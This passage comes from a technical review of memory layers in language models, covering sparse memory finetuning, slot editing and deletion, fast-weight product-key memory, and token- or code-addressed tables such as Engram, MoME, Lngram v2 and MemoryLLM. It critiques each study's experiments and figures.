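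Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) report firmer numbers in the second follow-up, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They trained on 60,000 four-option medical exam questions from MedMCQA. They inserted memories of 16,384 slots at layers 6, 12 and 18, and retrained 512 slots per layer at each step. In some versions the memory replaced the feed-forward layer, and in others they kept that layer and added the memory's output to it, scaled by a small factor. Their KL score uses the number of background reads for $b(i)$ instead of the number of batches, so it penalises heavily used slots more than the earlier version does.

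| Method | MedMCQA (%) | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.15 | 25.6 |
| Memory replaces layers, KL | 35.4 | 16.58 | 17.9 |
| Memory replaces layers, TF-IDF | 35.5 | 16.50 | 20.7 |
| Memory added, KL | 36.9 | 12.72 | 25.2 |
| Memory added, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 12.77 | 25.5 |
| Memory added, trained scale, KL | 37.8 | 13.14 | 22.3 |
| Memory added, trained scale, TF-IDF | 36.9 | 13.46 | 24.5 |
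| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.47 | 19.3 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8 | 18.91 | 16.3 |

The strongest evidence for sparse updates comes from the added memory with KL selection, which gained 2.5 points on MedMCQA and lost only 0.4 on TriviaQA, while LoRA gained 4.6 and lost 6.3. However, the sparse version also learned about half as much, and a gentler LoRA run might have forgotten less. Lin and colleagues addressed this by varying the learning rate and other settings for each method, but Gupta and colleagues used only one setting each for LoRA and full finetuning.

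When the memory replaced the original layers, TriviaQA scores fell by 5 to 8 points, but the slot updates may not be the cause. Removing three trained feed-forward layers does damage by itself, and the table has no scores from after the replacement but before the medical training. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the two stages. They also say their result matches Lin and colleagues' finding that replacing pretrained layers is too destructive, but Lin's paper has no such experiment, since its model had the memory layer throughout pretraining.

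KL and TF-IDF are easiest to compare in the two replacement versions, which learned equally well and had nearly the same perplexity. TF-IDF kept 2.8 points more on TriviaQA in that comparison. It also kept slightly more with the added memory and a fixed scale, but it gained only 0.2 points on MedMCQA there, so little forgetting would be expected. Gupta and colleagues suggest that KL keeps selecting the most heavily read slots, which may also hold factual knowledge. But memories trained on only 50,000 chat responses seem unlikely to hold such knowledge. Most of the facts TriviaQA tests were presumably in Qwen's original layers, and the retrained slots may have interfered with how the model retrieves them.

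Neither follow-up tests the split between specific and general slots very well. Both compare two rankings that favour specific slots, without a version that ranks by raw counts or picks slots at random. Gupta's memories also can't have many rare slots. Each token makes 64 reads from only 16,384 slots, so the average slot is read once every 256 tokens, compared with once every 8,192 in Lin's model. Gupta's training also eventually updates most of the table, since it runs for about 11,250 steps, enough to retrain each slot some 350 times on average. The follow-ups support the practical claim that sparse updates can cause little forgetting, but Lin's comparison with raw counts is still the main evidence for the split between specific and general slots.

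### Changing or deleting one entry

No published study seems to delete or edit individual slots in a pretrained product-key memory. The closest experiment, in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026), uses a small model that answers questions about some 40,000 invented facts. The model has a memory of 128 small experts and a router that picks two at a time. Each expert has 320 neurons, each with its own output vector, for a total of about 41,000 vectors. These are roughly comparable to slot values, though the model reaches them through a router rather than product keys.

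For each fact, one dominant expert received 93–98% of the routing weight. When Niu suppressed that expert at every step of the computation, recall of its facts fell to 17% on average, while suppressing a different expert left recall intact. Niu then edited facts by changing only the most active output vector in the dominant expert. In a set of facts the model had already answered confidently, every edit succeeded and about 0.1% of randomly chosen other facts changed. In a separate set of unrelated facts, 1.5% changed.

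Among facts that shared the edited expert, however, between 5% and 50% changed. The effect was larger for facts with similar hidden vectors. An output vector seems to belong to one fact when the edit is tested on random facts, but testing on facts from the same expert shows that it serves several. Similarly, a slot that is rarely used does not necessarily have only one meaning. Lin's benchmarks resemble the test on random facts, so they could easily miss damage to the nearest neighbours of a new fact.

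Niu also deleted a random 25% of the experts' parameters. The model still recalled 99.7% of single facts, but its accuracy on new questions that chain two facts together fell from 81% to 52%. Tests of single facts can therefore miss damage that appears when the model has to combine facts. The result does not show that each fact is spread over many output vectors, because deleting scattered parameters would leave each vector pointing in much the same direction.

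In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) edited a different kind of memory in a large pretrained model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, which looks up entries by short sequences of tokens instead of trained keys. They wrote 2,000 false facts into its memory table. When they used one wording and trained only the entries that the model reads at the end of the subject's name, the edits succeeded 99% of the time in that wording but 59% of the time in others. Their own method, which solves for changes that suit several wordings at once, reached 97% on new wordings. Rewording a prompt changes which token sequences it contains, so this result is stronger evidence about that kind of lookup than about product keys.

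Like TF-IDF, their method limits changes to frequently used entries, but it uses a penalty instead of a cut-off. Removing the penalty lowered the average of their three main scores only from 93.9 to 93.4, so protecting general entries mattered less there than in Lin's experiment. Cai and colleagues report that over 92% of new errors on unrelated questions involved a changed entry. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often the model also read changed entries for questions it still answered correctly.

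Restoring the old entries for one fact almost completely undid the edit to that fact, whereas restoring an equal number of other changed entries had no effect. This confirms where the new fact is stored, but not where the original one was.

*Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) gives each stored fact its own removable unit. It attaches these units to a frozen Qwen model and selects them by the similarity between a new question and the question stored with each unit. Deleting the units for one set of facts reduced recall of those facts from 98% to 1%, while recall of the others stayed at 97%. The deletion is this clean because the system is designed to store facts separately. A pretrained memory layer would have to develop that separation during training, and only deletion experiments could show whether it does.

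## Slots written while the model reads: fast-weight product-key memory

In one kind of product-key memory, the model fills the slots while it reads, so a program can log which text changed which slot. Pretraining leaves no such record. Tianyu Zhao and Llion Jones of Sakana AI presented this design in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, first in January 2026 and then in revised form at the ICML conference.

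The slots here are fast weights, which *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2026) describes as short-term storage controlled by another, trained network. Parameters that stay fixed after training are slow weights. Zhao and Jones used a small 12-layer language model with about 110 million parameters outside its memories. In the version they inspected most closely, layers 2 and 10 have fast memories and layer 6 has an ordinary trained one. Each memory has 262,144 slots. A fast memory has a single head that reads only 8 slots per token, so it's practical to print every slot used for an answer.

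### How a chunk of text changes the slots

The model normally works through a text in chunks of 512 tokens. At each token $t$, slow weights compute a query and a target $v^*_t$. The target comes from the next token, so the memory learns to return what followed a token when something similar appears later. Removing this "lookahead" did more harm than removing any other part tested.

The lookup uses product keys as usual, but it scores keys by their distance from the query instead of by dot product. If $w_{ti}$ is the weight of slot $i$ at token $t$, the memory returns

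$$\hat v_t=\sum_i w_{ti}\,v_i$$

At the end of the chunk, the model compares each $\hat v_t$ with its target and takes a gradient step to reduce the squared error. Apart from some rescaling of targets and gradients, the step changes a slot's value by

$$\Delta v_i=\eta\sum_t g_t\,w_{ti}\,(v^*_t-\hat v_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the sum covers the tokens in the chunk that read slot $i$. The gate $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from its input. It sets how much of the layer's output comes from the memory rather than from slow weights, and it also makes some tokens leave a stronger trace than others.

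A slot keeps its value if no token in the chunk reads it. Each chunk makes 4,096 reads, so a chunk can change at most 1.6% of the table. The half-keys also change, under a separate objective that spreads reads more evenly, so a slot's address can shift after the model has written to it.

Zhao and Jones can therefore trace a slot's contents to the token that produced the query, the next token that supplied the target, and the surrounding text. They show these details only for the latest write to each slot.

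### What the latest write leaves out

A record of the latest write only partly describes a slot's value, because the rule adds a correction to what the slot already contains, and the size of that correction depends on the other slots the token reads.

Suppose values are single numbers. Slot P contains 4 from an earlier token, and slot Q is empty. A new token has a target of 10 and reads both slots with weights of a half. With a step size of 1 and an open gate, four passes over the same token give:

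| | Slot P | Slot Q | Memory returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After one pass | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| After two passes | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| After three passes | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| After four passes | 11.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

In the log, both slots would have the same token as their latest write. Their average is nearly right, but P is too high and Q is too low. The earlier token left a difference of 4 between them, which never shrinks because both slots receive the same correction each time.

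Such overlaps are common in long texts. Zhao and Jones measured slot use over stretches of about 32,000 tokens, long enough for the number of reads to equal the number of slots in the table. On LAMBADA, one of their collections of long documents, the model read 32% of the slots, and 83% of its reads went to slots it read more than once. About half of the slots in use were therefore read only once, and the rest were read five or six times on average. The log could describe a slot almost completely if the slot started empty and was read once, but for a slot read repeatedly it gives only the last of several contributions.

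### Retrieving a six-digit number

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model must recall a short statement hidden in a long filler text. Zhao and Jones examined an example in which a haystack of about 4,000 tokens contained five needles, each linking an ID to a six-digit value. The model had to give the value for ID-8320, which was 964876. It read the haystack four times, writing to memory each time, before it answered.

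For each digit, the team listed the eight slots the model read in layer 2 and the eight in layer 10. They marked a slot as a hit if its latest write had stored the digit the model had to produce next. About two thirds of the slots were hits, and the model produced all six digits correctly.

Roughly nine in ten slots were hits in layer 2, compared with 20 out of 48 in layer 10. When the model had to produce the first digit, layer 10 had no hits. Two of its slots held text from the needle for ID-97d9, and others held text from filler, such as "a bottle of water". The model still answered 9, and seven of the eight slots in layer 2 held that digit.

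The first digit is also the most informative about addressing, because the token just before it is the same in all five needles and only the ID further back distinguishes them. Layer 2 still mostly found the right needle, so a slot's address can depend on context even though other slots share each half of its key.

The slot numbers also make the shared half-keys visible. If the numbering goes row by row through a grid of 512 × 512, starting from zero, the slots that layer 2 read for the first digit are:

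| Slot | Row | Column | Latest write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161817 | 316 | 25 | 9, from ID-8320 |
| 161945 | 316 | 153 | 9, from ID-8320 |
| 162198 | 316 | 406 | 9, from ID-8320 |
| 162216 | 316 | 424 | 9, from ID-8320 |
| 14361 | 28 | 25 | 9, from ID-8320 |
| 14760 | 28 | 424 | 9, from ID-8320 |
| 28697 | 56 | 25 | 9, from ID-8320 |
| 129049 | 252 | 25 | filler about a hand |

The one miss is in the same column as three of the hits, so it may be an accidental read caused by the shared half-key. The model may instead have written the needle there too and then written something else over it, in which case the slot could still contribute to the right digit even though it counts as a miss.

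Some of the wrong slots held digits from needles that were not in this haystack. These digits presumably came from other texts, because all the texts in a batch share the fast memory. Another wrong slot, in layer 10, was empty, and the model read it only because a lookup always returns eight slots.

*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* describes the result as distributed storage in which agreement among slots makes up for individual errors. At least in layer 2, the storage looks more like a set of copies, because the model writes each digit to eight slots at once and later retrieves most of those slots. If a pretrained memory kept copies like these, deleting one slot at a time would not show whether its slots held copies or a mixture.

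The example doesn't show how much each slot contributed, because the team lists the slots without their weights, and a hit with a tiny weight hardly matters. Other parts of the model could also have helped, since it has attention over nearby text and a layer that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state. The needle was about 90% of the way through the haystack, roughly 400 tokens from the end. Removing the hits and asking again would show whether the answer depended on them.

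It is also a single success under favourable conditions, since the model read the text four times. According to the ICML poster, accuracy on these tests was 70–90%. The team trained the model on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, but it could retrieve needles from contexts of 128,000.

### Gates and unfamiliar names

Zhao and Jones also recorded the gates while the model read the Wikipedia article on Sakana AI, which was not in its training data. For this test, they updated the slots every 32 tokens instead of every 512. The gate in layer 2 stayed high for nearly every token, so this layer's memory seems to act as a general store of recent text. This fits the needle example, where layer 2 supplied most of the hits.

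In layer 10, the gate was much more selective and rose sharply at names such as "Sakana AI", "David Ha", "Llion Jones" and "Ren Ito". The team concludes that the model uses its slow weights for general patterns of language and its fast memory for new entities that matter in the current text.

But one article isn't enough to tell whether the gate responds to unfamiliar names or to names in general. A simple check would be to compare the gate at "Ren Ito" with the gates at Google and Nvidia, which appear in the same article and must have been common in the training data. The gate might instead respond to uncertainty about the next token, since names tend to be hard to predict.

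It isn't clear why the gate is high when a name first appears, since the memory can't yet contain anything about that person from the article. One possible reason is that the gate also controls the strength of the write, so a high value could help the model store the name for later. Comparing the gate at first and later mentions of a name would help separate storing from retrieving. A high gate value reflects the whole memory's contribution at a token and doesn't identify a slot for the name.

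### The fast memory and the trained one

Zhao and Jones describe the fast memory as episodic, meaning it holds what the model has just read, and the standard trained parts as semantic, meaning they hold general knowledge. Their perplexity results broadly support this. Adding only trained product-key memories improved predictions by a fairly steady amount throughout a document. With fast memories, the improvement was less even, and perplexity dropped suddenly at some points. They suspect that these drops occur where the model uses something from an earlier sequence, which only the fast memory can carry over.

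Freezing the fast slots gave more direct evidence. It raised perplexity significantly on two collections of long documents, but less on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. So continuing to write to the slots matters more when there is more earlier text to remember. The fast memory also helped on long question-answering texts in three types of model that actively used it. The type with full attention in every layer was not among them, probably because full attention already gives access to the earlier text.

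However, the contents of a fast slot don't last. In another experiment, the model read about 4 million tokens from each of six specialist fields in turn, including mathematics, law and patents, while its slow weights stayed frozen. Its predictions for each field improved after it read text from that field, but the gains often disappeared as it moved on to others. The ICML abstract of *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* gives this problem more prominence than the original abstract, which focused on long contexts and didn't mention retention.

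This is unsurprising given the amount of writing. At 8 slots per token, 4 million tokens produce 32 million reads, or about 122 for each slot in a layer, so after one field the latest write to an average slot is only one of more than a hundred. A complete log would still list every write, but the slot would no longer have a simple origin such as "the 9 after ID-8320".

### Why a log of pretraining would tell us less

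The average slot in the 2019 memory gets about 14 million reads during training, and nobody records what each one changes. Recording them would be possible in principle, though very expensive. Even so, the entries would be harder to interpret than those for a fast slot, because the two kinds of update have different aims. With plain gradient descent, a single read at token $t$ changes the value by

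$$\text{fast slot: }\ \eta\,g_t\,w_{ti}\,(v^*_t-\hat v_t)\qquad\qquad \text{pretrained slot: }\ -\eta\,w_{ti}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_t}$$

where $L$ is the error in the whole model's predictions and $m_t$ is the memory layer's output. A fast slot moves towards a target that comes from one known token. A pretrained slot moves in whatever direction would have improved the model's predictions, given everything the other layers were doing at that moment. If a feed-forward layer already supplied "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in", the memory might receive almost no push towards "Warsaw". A log could say which sentence caused the update, but the update might have little to do with the sentence's meaning.

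A log of pretraining would be even harder to interpret, because the optimiser has momentum and the rest of the model drifts during training. In a fast memory, the slow weights that compute queries and targets stay fixed while the model reads, although a query in layer 10 can still change when the memory in layer 2 changes.

We therefore can't expect pretrained slots to be as easy to label as the ones in the needle example. The fast memory could still help us study them, because we know what was recently written to its slots. An experimenter could hide the log, try to infer a slot's contents from its value alone, and then check the answer against the log. Vocabulary projection would need adapting, since a fast value approximates an internal target vector rather than directly promoting a token. If a method couldn't recover a digit written a few hundred tokens earlier, it would be hard to trust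 on a pretrained slot with 14 million unrecorded reads.

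## Memory tables addressed by words, phrases or discrete codes

In a fast-weight memory, researchers know what the model last wrote to a slot. In several designs from 2026, they instead know which inputs can read a slot, because the design limits them, but training determines the slot's contents. These designs are useful comparisons for product-key memories, where training determines both which inputs read a slot and what it contains.

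*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Engram, a table that the model addresses with the last two or three tokens. *MoME* gives each token several slots and selects among them based on context. *Lngram v2* (Zheng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) converts the hidden vector into short codes and uses those as addresses. *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual feed-forward layers but gives them only the current token as input.

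| Design | What selects a slot | Known from the design | Needs measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engram | the last two or three tokens | every phrase that can reach the slot | what the slot adds, and when its gate is open |
| MoME | the token, then the context | the token that reaches the slot | which contexts select it, and what it adds |
| Lngram v2 | two or three successive codes | the code sequence that reaches the slot | what the codes respond to, and what the slot adds |
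| MemoryLLM | the token | how strongly each key responds to each token | what the values add |

### How unrelated phrases end up in one slot

Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals and spacing, which shrinks a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens by 23%. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, and converts each sequence into eight slot numbers, one for each of eight tables. It then joins the 16 vectors stored in those slots. The published sizes imply that each table has about 2.26 million slots and that each slot holds 80 numbers.

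The conversion is a hash, a fixed arithmetic rule that ignores meaning, so anyone can work out which phrases lead to a slot without running the model. But there are far more possible phrases than slots. The merged vocabulary of about 99,000 tokens can form 9.8 billion pairs and nearly a quadrillion triples, so on average each slot is shared by about 4,300 possible pairs or 430 million possible triples. Most of these never occur in real text, but many do, so unrelated phrases end up sharing a slot.

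In a simplified version, each phrase has a number, and its slot is the remainder when that number is divided by the size of the table.

| Phrase | Number | Slot in a table of 7 | Slot in a table of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 23 | 2 | 3 |
| cricket score | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| drugs test | 38 | 3 | 3 |

"Milky Way" shares a slot with "cricket score" in one table and with "drugs test" in the other, but neither phrase shares both of its slots. Engram likewise uses eight tables so that triples sharing a slot in one table are unlikely to share a slot in another. If a billion different triples occurred in the training text, each slot would serve about 440 of them, but the chance that even one other triple shared two of a given triple's eight slots would be under 1%.

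In a product-key memory, slots share halves of their keys, but each slot has its own value. Engram instead gives each phrase a nearly unique combination of slots, but the phrase shares the value in each slot with other phrases.

Training adjusts a slot each time any phrase that maps to it occurs, so common phrases have the most influence on what it stores. If one phrase occurs 100,000 times and 440 others occur ten times each, the common one accounts for 96% of the reads. A rare name may have eight slots that all mainly serve other phrases, and the model has to recover what it needs from their combination. So even when every phrase that maps to a slot is known, the slot may hold only part of the information about one phrase, mixed with information about others.

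The gate can only partly correct for collisions. With $e_t$ for the 16 joined vectors and $h_t$ for the hidden vector, which has $d$ numbers, the layer computes

$$\alpha_t=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_t)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{output}=\alpha_t\,W_V e_t$$

Here "norm" rescales a vector to a standard length, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the stored vector doesn't suit the context, $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero. But $\alpha_t$ scales all 16 slots together, so it can't suppress just one slot that is used mostly for another phrase.

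One feature makes Engram's slots easier to interpret than those of Memory+. The product $W_V e_t$ is a sum of 16 terms, one for each slot, and a single number scales the whole sum. A slot therefore pushes in a fixed direction whatever the context, whereas the gate in Memory+ can change the direction. (Engram also has a short convolution that mixes in nearby positions, but removing it only marginally worsened the model.)

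### Switching Engram off

Cheng and colleagues trained a 30-layer model with Engram at layers 2 and 15 and compared it with a mixture-of-experts model that had the same total parameter count and training data. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later model, has Engram layers at the same two depths.

After training, the team suppressed the output of the tables and tested the model again. It kept 29–44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks and 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the answer. The two extremes were TriviaQA and C3, a multiple-choice reading test in Chinese. Applying those percentages to the scores of the trained model gives the last row of this table:

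| Model | TriviaQA | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 4.1bn parameters | 33.0 | 57.7 |
| Mixture of experts, 26.7bn | 48.8 | 60.1 |
| Engram, 26.7bn | 50.7 | 63.6 |
| Engram, tables switched off | about 15 | about 59 |

The mixture of experts, which has no tables, scores only 1.9 points lower than the model with Engram on TriviaQA and 0.2 points lower on PopQA, another test of factual recall. This complicates Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that Engram is the "primary repository for parametric knowledge", but it fits Jelassi and colleagues' finding that factual recall follows the total number of parameters. The tables barely increased how many facts the model could recall, but training made the model depend heavily on them.

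The Engram model may depend on its memory tables for the facts themselves or for recognising names. An ordinary language model needs several layers to work out who a name refers to. In an example that Cheng and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, the hidden vector at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represents a country, then a royal title, and only at layer 6 Diana herself. Engram seems to shorten this process. At the last token of named entities, the hidden vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the mixture-of-experts model.

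If later layers rely on Engram to identify Diana, switching it off would stop them from retrieving facts about her, even if they stored all of those facts. Reading comprehension would suffer less because attention can match words in the question to the same words in the passage. The test therefore can't distinguish slots that hold facts from slots that identify names.

Turning the tables off also causes some general disruption, because the model never trained without them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and concentrate on the two kinds of task where they consider the results clearest. Disruption can't explain all the results, since the model kept 93% of its C3 score, more than it could have kept by guessing.

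Engram's gains over the mixture of experts also extend well beyond factual knowledge. The largest gain, 7.5 points, was on a benchmark of classical Chinese poetry, where a table of fixed phrases might be expected to help, but Engram also gained 5.0 points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. According to the team, lookups mean the early layers don't have to assemble familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network for reasoning.

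The gate gives some idea of which phrases the model uses. It opened at the ends of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", and of set phrases such as "By the way". It also opened in Chinese text, for instance at the name of the physician Zhang Zhongjing. "By the way" states no fact, so the slots are evidently used for fixed wording as well as names.

These examples don't measure how common such patterns are. The model computes eight gates per token, and Cheng and colleagues displayed the ones that corresponded best to meaningful patterns, noting that some of the others had no interpretable pattern. The design also partly explains why the gate opens at the end of a phrase, since the lookup can't cover the whole phrase until its last token arrives.

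### Several slots for one word

Engram looks up the same slots for "the bank" in a text about savings and in a text about a river. MoME instead gives "bank" its own row of slots, and a router chooses among them using the hidden vector. In the model with the most detailed measurements, each row has 12 slots and each routing head picks two. Each slot serves only one token, so a slot for "bank" is never used for "lender" or "shore".

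The choice within a row is less specific to the word, because each head uses the same 12 scoring vectors for every token in the vocabulary. A slot's address therefore combines a token with one of 12 shared conditions, much as a product key combines a row with a column. The hidden vector also carries information about the current token, so the same condition can pick out different kinds of context for different words.

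*MoME* illustrates the routing with "bank", "bug" and "drive" at a single head of a Qwen-style model. For each word, two prompts using the same sense led mainly to one slot, and a prompt using another sense led to a different one. For "bank", the prompts about depositing a cheque and opening a savings account shared a slot, while the prompt about a canoe scraping the muddy bank led to another.

Examples like these are easy to find by searching many heads. In the model used for the larger test, the busiest slot at a head receives about 62% of the weight on average. If each head chose its busiest slot 62% of the time regardless of the word's sense, then at about 15% of heads, or 21 out of 144, two prompts about finance would share that slot and a prompt about a river would miss it. The three published words are more persuasive because one head separates all of them, which would happen by chance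 at only about 0.3% of heads. But the Qwen-style model has 112 heads, and the team also chose the words.

For a more systematic test, the team used Word-in-Context, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, used in either the same sense or different senses. They kept pairs in which the word was a single token, was spelled the same in both sentences, and came late enough in each for the model to have seen some context. That left 670 of 6,828 pairs, 354 with the same sense and 316 with different senses. They compared the routing at 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 memory layers.

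The first measure compares how a head distributes its weight over the 12 slots. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two distributions and $m$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q_1\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q_2\,\|\,m)$$

With logarithms in base 2, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no slot in common. At 117 of the 144 heads, the average divergence was larger for different senses than for the same sense. The second measure counts how many of the two selected slots the two sentences share. Sentences with the same sense shared more slots at 110 heads.

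If sense made no difference, one would expect about 72 heads to point each way. A count of 117 would be more than seven standard deviations above that if the heads were independent, but they are far from independent. They all processed the same sentences, and the 12 heads in a layer work from the same hidden vector, so a feature of the sample that happens to affect one head could easily affect dozens.

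The effects are small even where they are largest. At head 8 of layer 11, the divergence was 0.093 higher for different senses, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.136. The overlap score at the same head differed by 0.094. That score corrects for chance,

$$\tilde o=\frac{o-K^2/M}{K-K^2/M}$$

where $o$ is the number of shared slots, $K=2$ and $M=12$. A difference of 0.094 therefore means that sentences with the same sense shared about 0.16 more slots out of two. A person who knew only which slots this head had chosen would be a poor judge of the sense.

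This head also has a nearly closed injection gate, so its choice of slots hardly affects the model. When the team weighted each pair by how far the gates were open, the largest effect was 0.059, at head 6 of layer 7. Fifteen heads had weighted intervals entirely above zero, compared with about four expected by chance, though that estimate again assumes the heads are independent. Most of the largest unweighted differences were in the middle layers, where the memory adds least.

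Another weakness of the sample is that only 81 of the 362 words appear in pairs of both kinds, so much of the comparison is between different words. Words with several common senses may occur in more varied contexts, which would make their routing vary more even if the router were insensitive to sense. The authors point out this problem and say that causal interventions are needed to establish whether sense-sensitive routing improves the model's answers.

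Training comparisons show at least that choosing slots by context is useful. The models compared had the same basic architecture and computing budget, and each was trained once. They were evaluated on bits per byte, a measure of text prediction where lower is better, and CORE, an average over 22 benchmarks where higher is better.

| Memory | Bits per byte | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7042 | 0.2843 |
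| Several slots per token, chosen by the token alone | 0.7044 | 0.2853 |
| Several slots per token, fixed random choice | 0.7018 | 0.2768 |
| Several slots per token, chosen by context (MoME) | 0.6990 | 0.2941 |
| One slot per hashed pair of tokens | 0.6943 | 0.2871 |
| Engram, adapted | 0.7029 | 0.2698 |

MoME beat both versions that ignore context. A random choice of slots still gave nearly half of MoME's improvement in text prediction, so some of the benefit comes from having more parameters attached to each token. The simplest phrase table, which uses only the last two tokens, predicted text best. Engram's poor result is weak evidence about the original design because the adaptation left out part of it.

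### Codes computed from the hidden vector

Zheng and colleagues designed Lngram v2 for models that process images as well as text. An image has no words to hash, so the layer derives its addresses from the hidden vector. It projects the vector onto 128 routes, each a group of four numbers, and keeps only whether each number is positive. Each route therefore has 16 possible codes.

On each route, the current code and those of the previous one or two positions select a slot. Each of the $16^2=256$ possible pairs and $16^3=4{,}096$ possible triples has its own slot, so the exact code sequence behind every slot is known. But the projection is trained, so what a code responds to has to be found by experiment.

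The team did this for two layers of a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters, using 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, 7,000 as references and 3,000 for testing. For each test item, they found the ten reference items whose 128 codes differed least from its own and used them to predict whether a concept was in the caption, somewhere in the image or in that part of the image. They made the same predictions from full hidden vectors and from nuisance information such as image source and position.

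The scores are average precision, which is 1 when every true case ranks above every false one. The last column shows what share of the hidden vector's advantage over the nuisance baseline the codes retain.

| Layer | Concept is... | Hidden vector | 128 codes | Nuisance only | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in the caption | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0.017 | 82% |
| 1 | in this part of the image | 0.470 | 0.397 | 0.008 | 84% |
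| 1 | in the image | 0.318 | 0.274 | 0.039 | 84% |
| 13 | in the caption | 0.207 | 0.153 | 0.017 | 71% |
| 13 | in this part of the image | 0.403 | 0.268 | 0.008 | 66% |
| 13 | in the image | 0.286 | 0.222 | 0.039 | 74% |

So the codes together preserve much of what the hidden vector encodes about visible objects. Single codes also have some meaning. There were 16,304 possible links between a code and a concept in the reference images. Of the 14,002 that could be checked on the test images, 9,220 (66%) held up. In the clearest published example, one code in layer 1 raised the probability of a giraffe from 2.4% to 21.7%. A code in layer 13 raised the probability of a person from 54% to 63%.

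A label such as "giraffe" would still be wrong for that first code most of the time. The two layers have 4,096 codes in total, so each code has more than two confirmed links on average, though one concept can count more than once because the team tested it in three ways.

Concepts also appear to be spread over many codes. Using all 128 routes gave 2 to 12 times the average precision of the single best route for each case. Adding up the effects of individual codes retained 32–55% of the hidden vector's advantage, while comparing whole sets of codes retained 66–84%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that much of the meaning lies in combinations of codes.

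Some of this spreading is unavoidable because each route has only 16 codes, so each code has to cover a wide range of inputs. If a code occurs in one case out of 16, the probability of a giraffe given that code can't exceed $16\times 2.4\%$, or about 38%, even if every giraffe leads to it. The comparison between added effects and whole sets of codes also uses two different prediction methods, which may explain part of the gap.

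A slot in the table could be considerably more specific than any of these codes, because two or three codes in succession select each slot. The COCO experiment examined only the codes, so it doesn't show what the stored values contain.

Testing with photographs can also show that a code responds to giraffes, but not that it stores a fact such as Marie Curie's birthplace, which isn't visible in a picture of her. Photographs also have no equivalent of rewording a sentence while keeping the fact the same. The results are about recognizing common objects and apply to stored facts only by analogy.

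### Feed-forward layers that see one token

MemoryLLM simplifies the input instead of the memory. In this design, which Apple researchers trained with up to about a billion parameters, every feed-forward layer receives only the initial vector of the current token, with no earlier text mixed in:

$$X_{L+1}=X_L+\mathrm{Attn}(X_L)+\mathrm{FF}_L(X_0)$$

Each feed-forward layer's output for a given token never changes, so it can be calculated once and stored in a table. An analyst can also list how strongly each key responds to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens without searching a corpus for examples.

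Jaiswal and colleagues grouped the tokens by which keys they used in the first layer and found groups for punctuation, personal names and places, among others. Tokens with similar initial vectors necessarily get similar responses from the keys, so some grouping would occur regardless of what training stored. Comparing these groups with groups formed from the initial vectors alone would show how much the keys add. The groups also describe sets of keys, and a set can be recognisable even if no single key in it is.

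The team reports that this memory matters more for tasks that require retrieval than for logical tasks. The design performs worse than a conventional model. A second version, Flex-MemoryLLM, narrows the gap by giving some of the feed-forward parameters access to context again. Apparently a table addressed by words can't reproduce a useful part of what ordinary feed-forward layers do.

### What this means for the surface-pattern hypothesis

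Engram shows that a model can rely heavily on a phrase table when it answers factual questions. Its slots would fail a strict rewording test by design, because "Diana, Princess of Wales" and "the first wife of Prince Charles" lead to different slots. The better TriviaQA scores of Meta's models could therefore come from slots that respond only to names and fixed phrases. The success of the two-token table in the MoME experiments supports the same point for text prediction in general.

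However, a slot's address alone doesn't show what the slot contributes. A slot that the model reads at "Marie Curie" might help identify her, raise the probability of "Warsaw", or both. Cai and colleagues wrote new facts into the slots that a model with a similar memory reads at the end of a subject's name, so such slots can hold facts, whether or not pretraining normally puts them there.

Applying these findings to product-key slots is harder, mainly because Engram uses fixed word-based addresses that training cannot change. In a product-key memory, training shapes both the query and the half-keys, so slots could respond to a person under several names, or to a topic, if that improved predictions more. The usefulness of phrase tables shows that surface patterns are worth storing, but not that a memory that learns its addresses will specialise in those patterns.

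The best position in the model also differs. In a 12-layer model, Cheng and colleagues got the best result from a single Engram module at layer 2, and the benefit shrank in deeper layers. Lample and colleagues found that product-key memory mostly worked better in deeper layers, which is moderate evidence that its slots don't mainly act as a phrase table. However, the models are very different, and uneven slot use complicates the comparison.

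Zheng and colleagues also compared the two kinds of memory by adding each to the same pretrained model and training on about 5 billion more tokens. Lngram v2 raised the average over ten benchmarks from 47.25 to 47.93, while a product-key memory left it at 47.24. The product-key result comes from a single run, and a memory added so late may not have had time to learn much. Still, a result from one kind of table clearly needn't hold for another.

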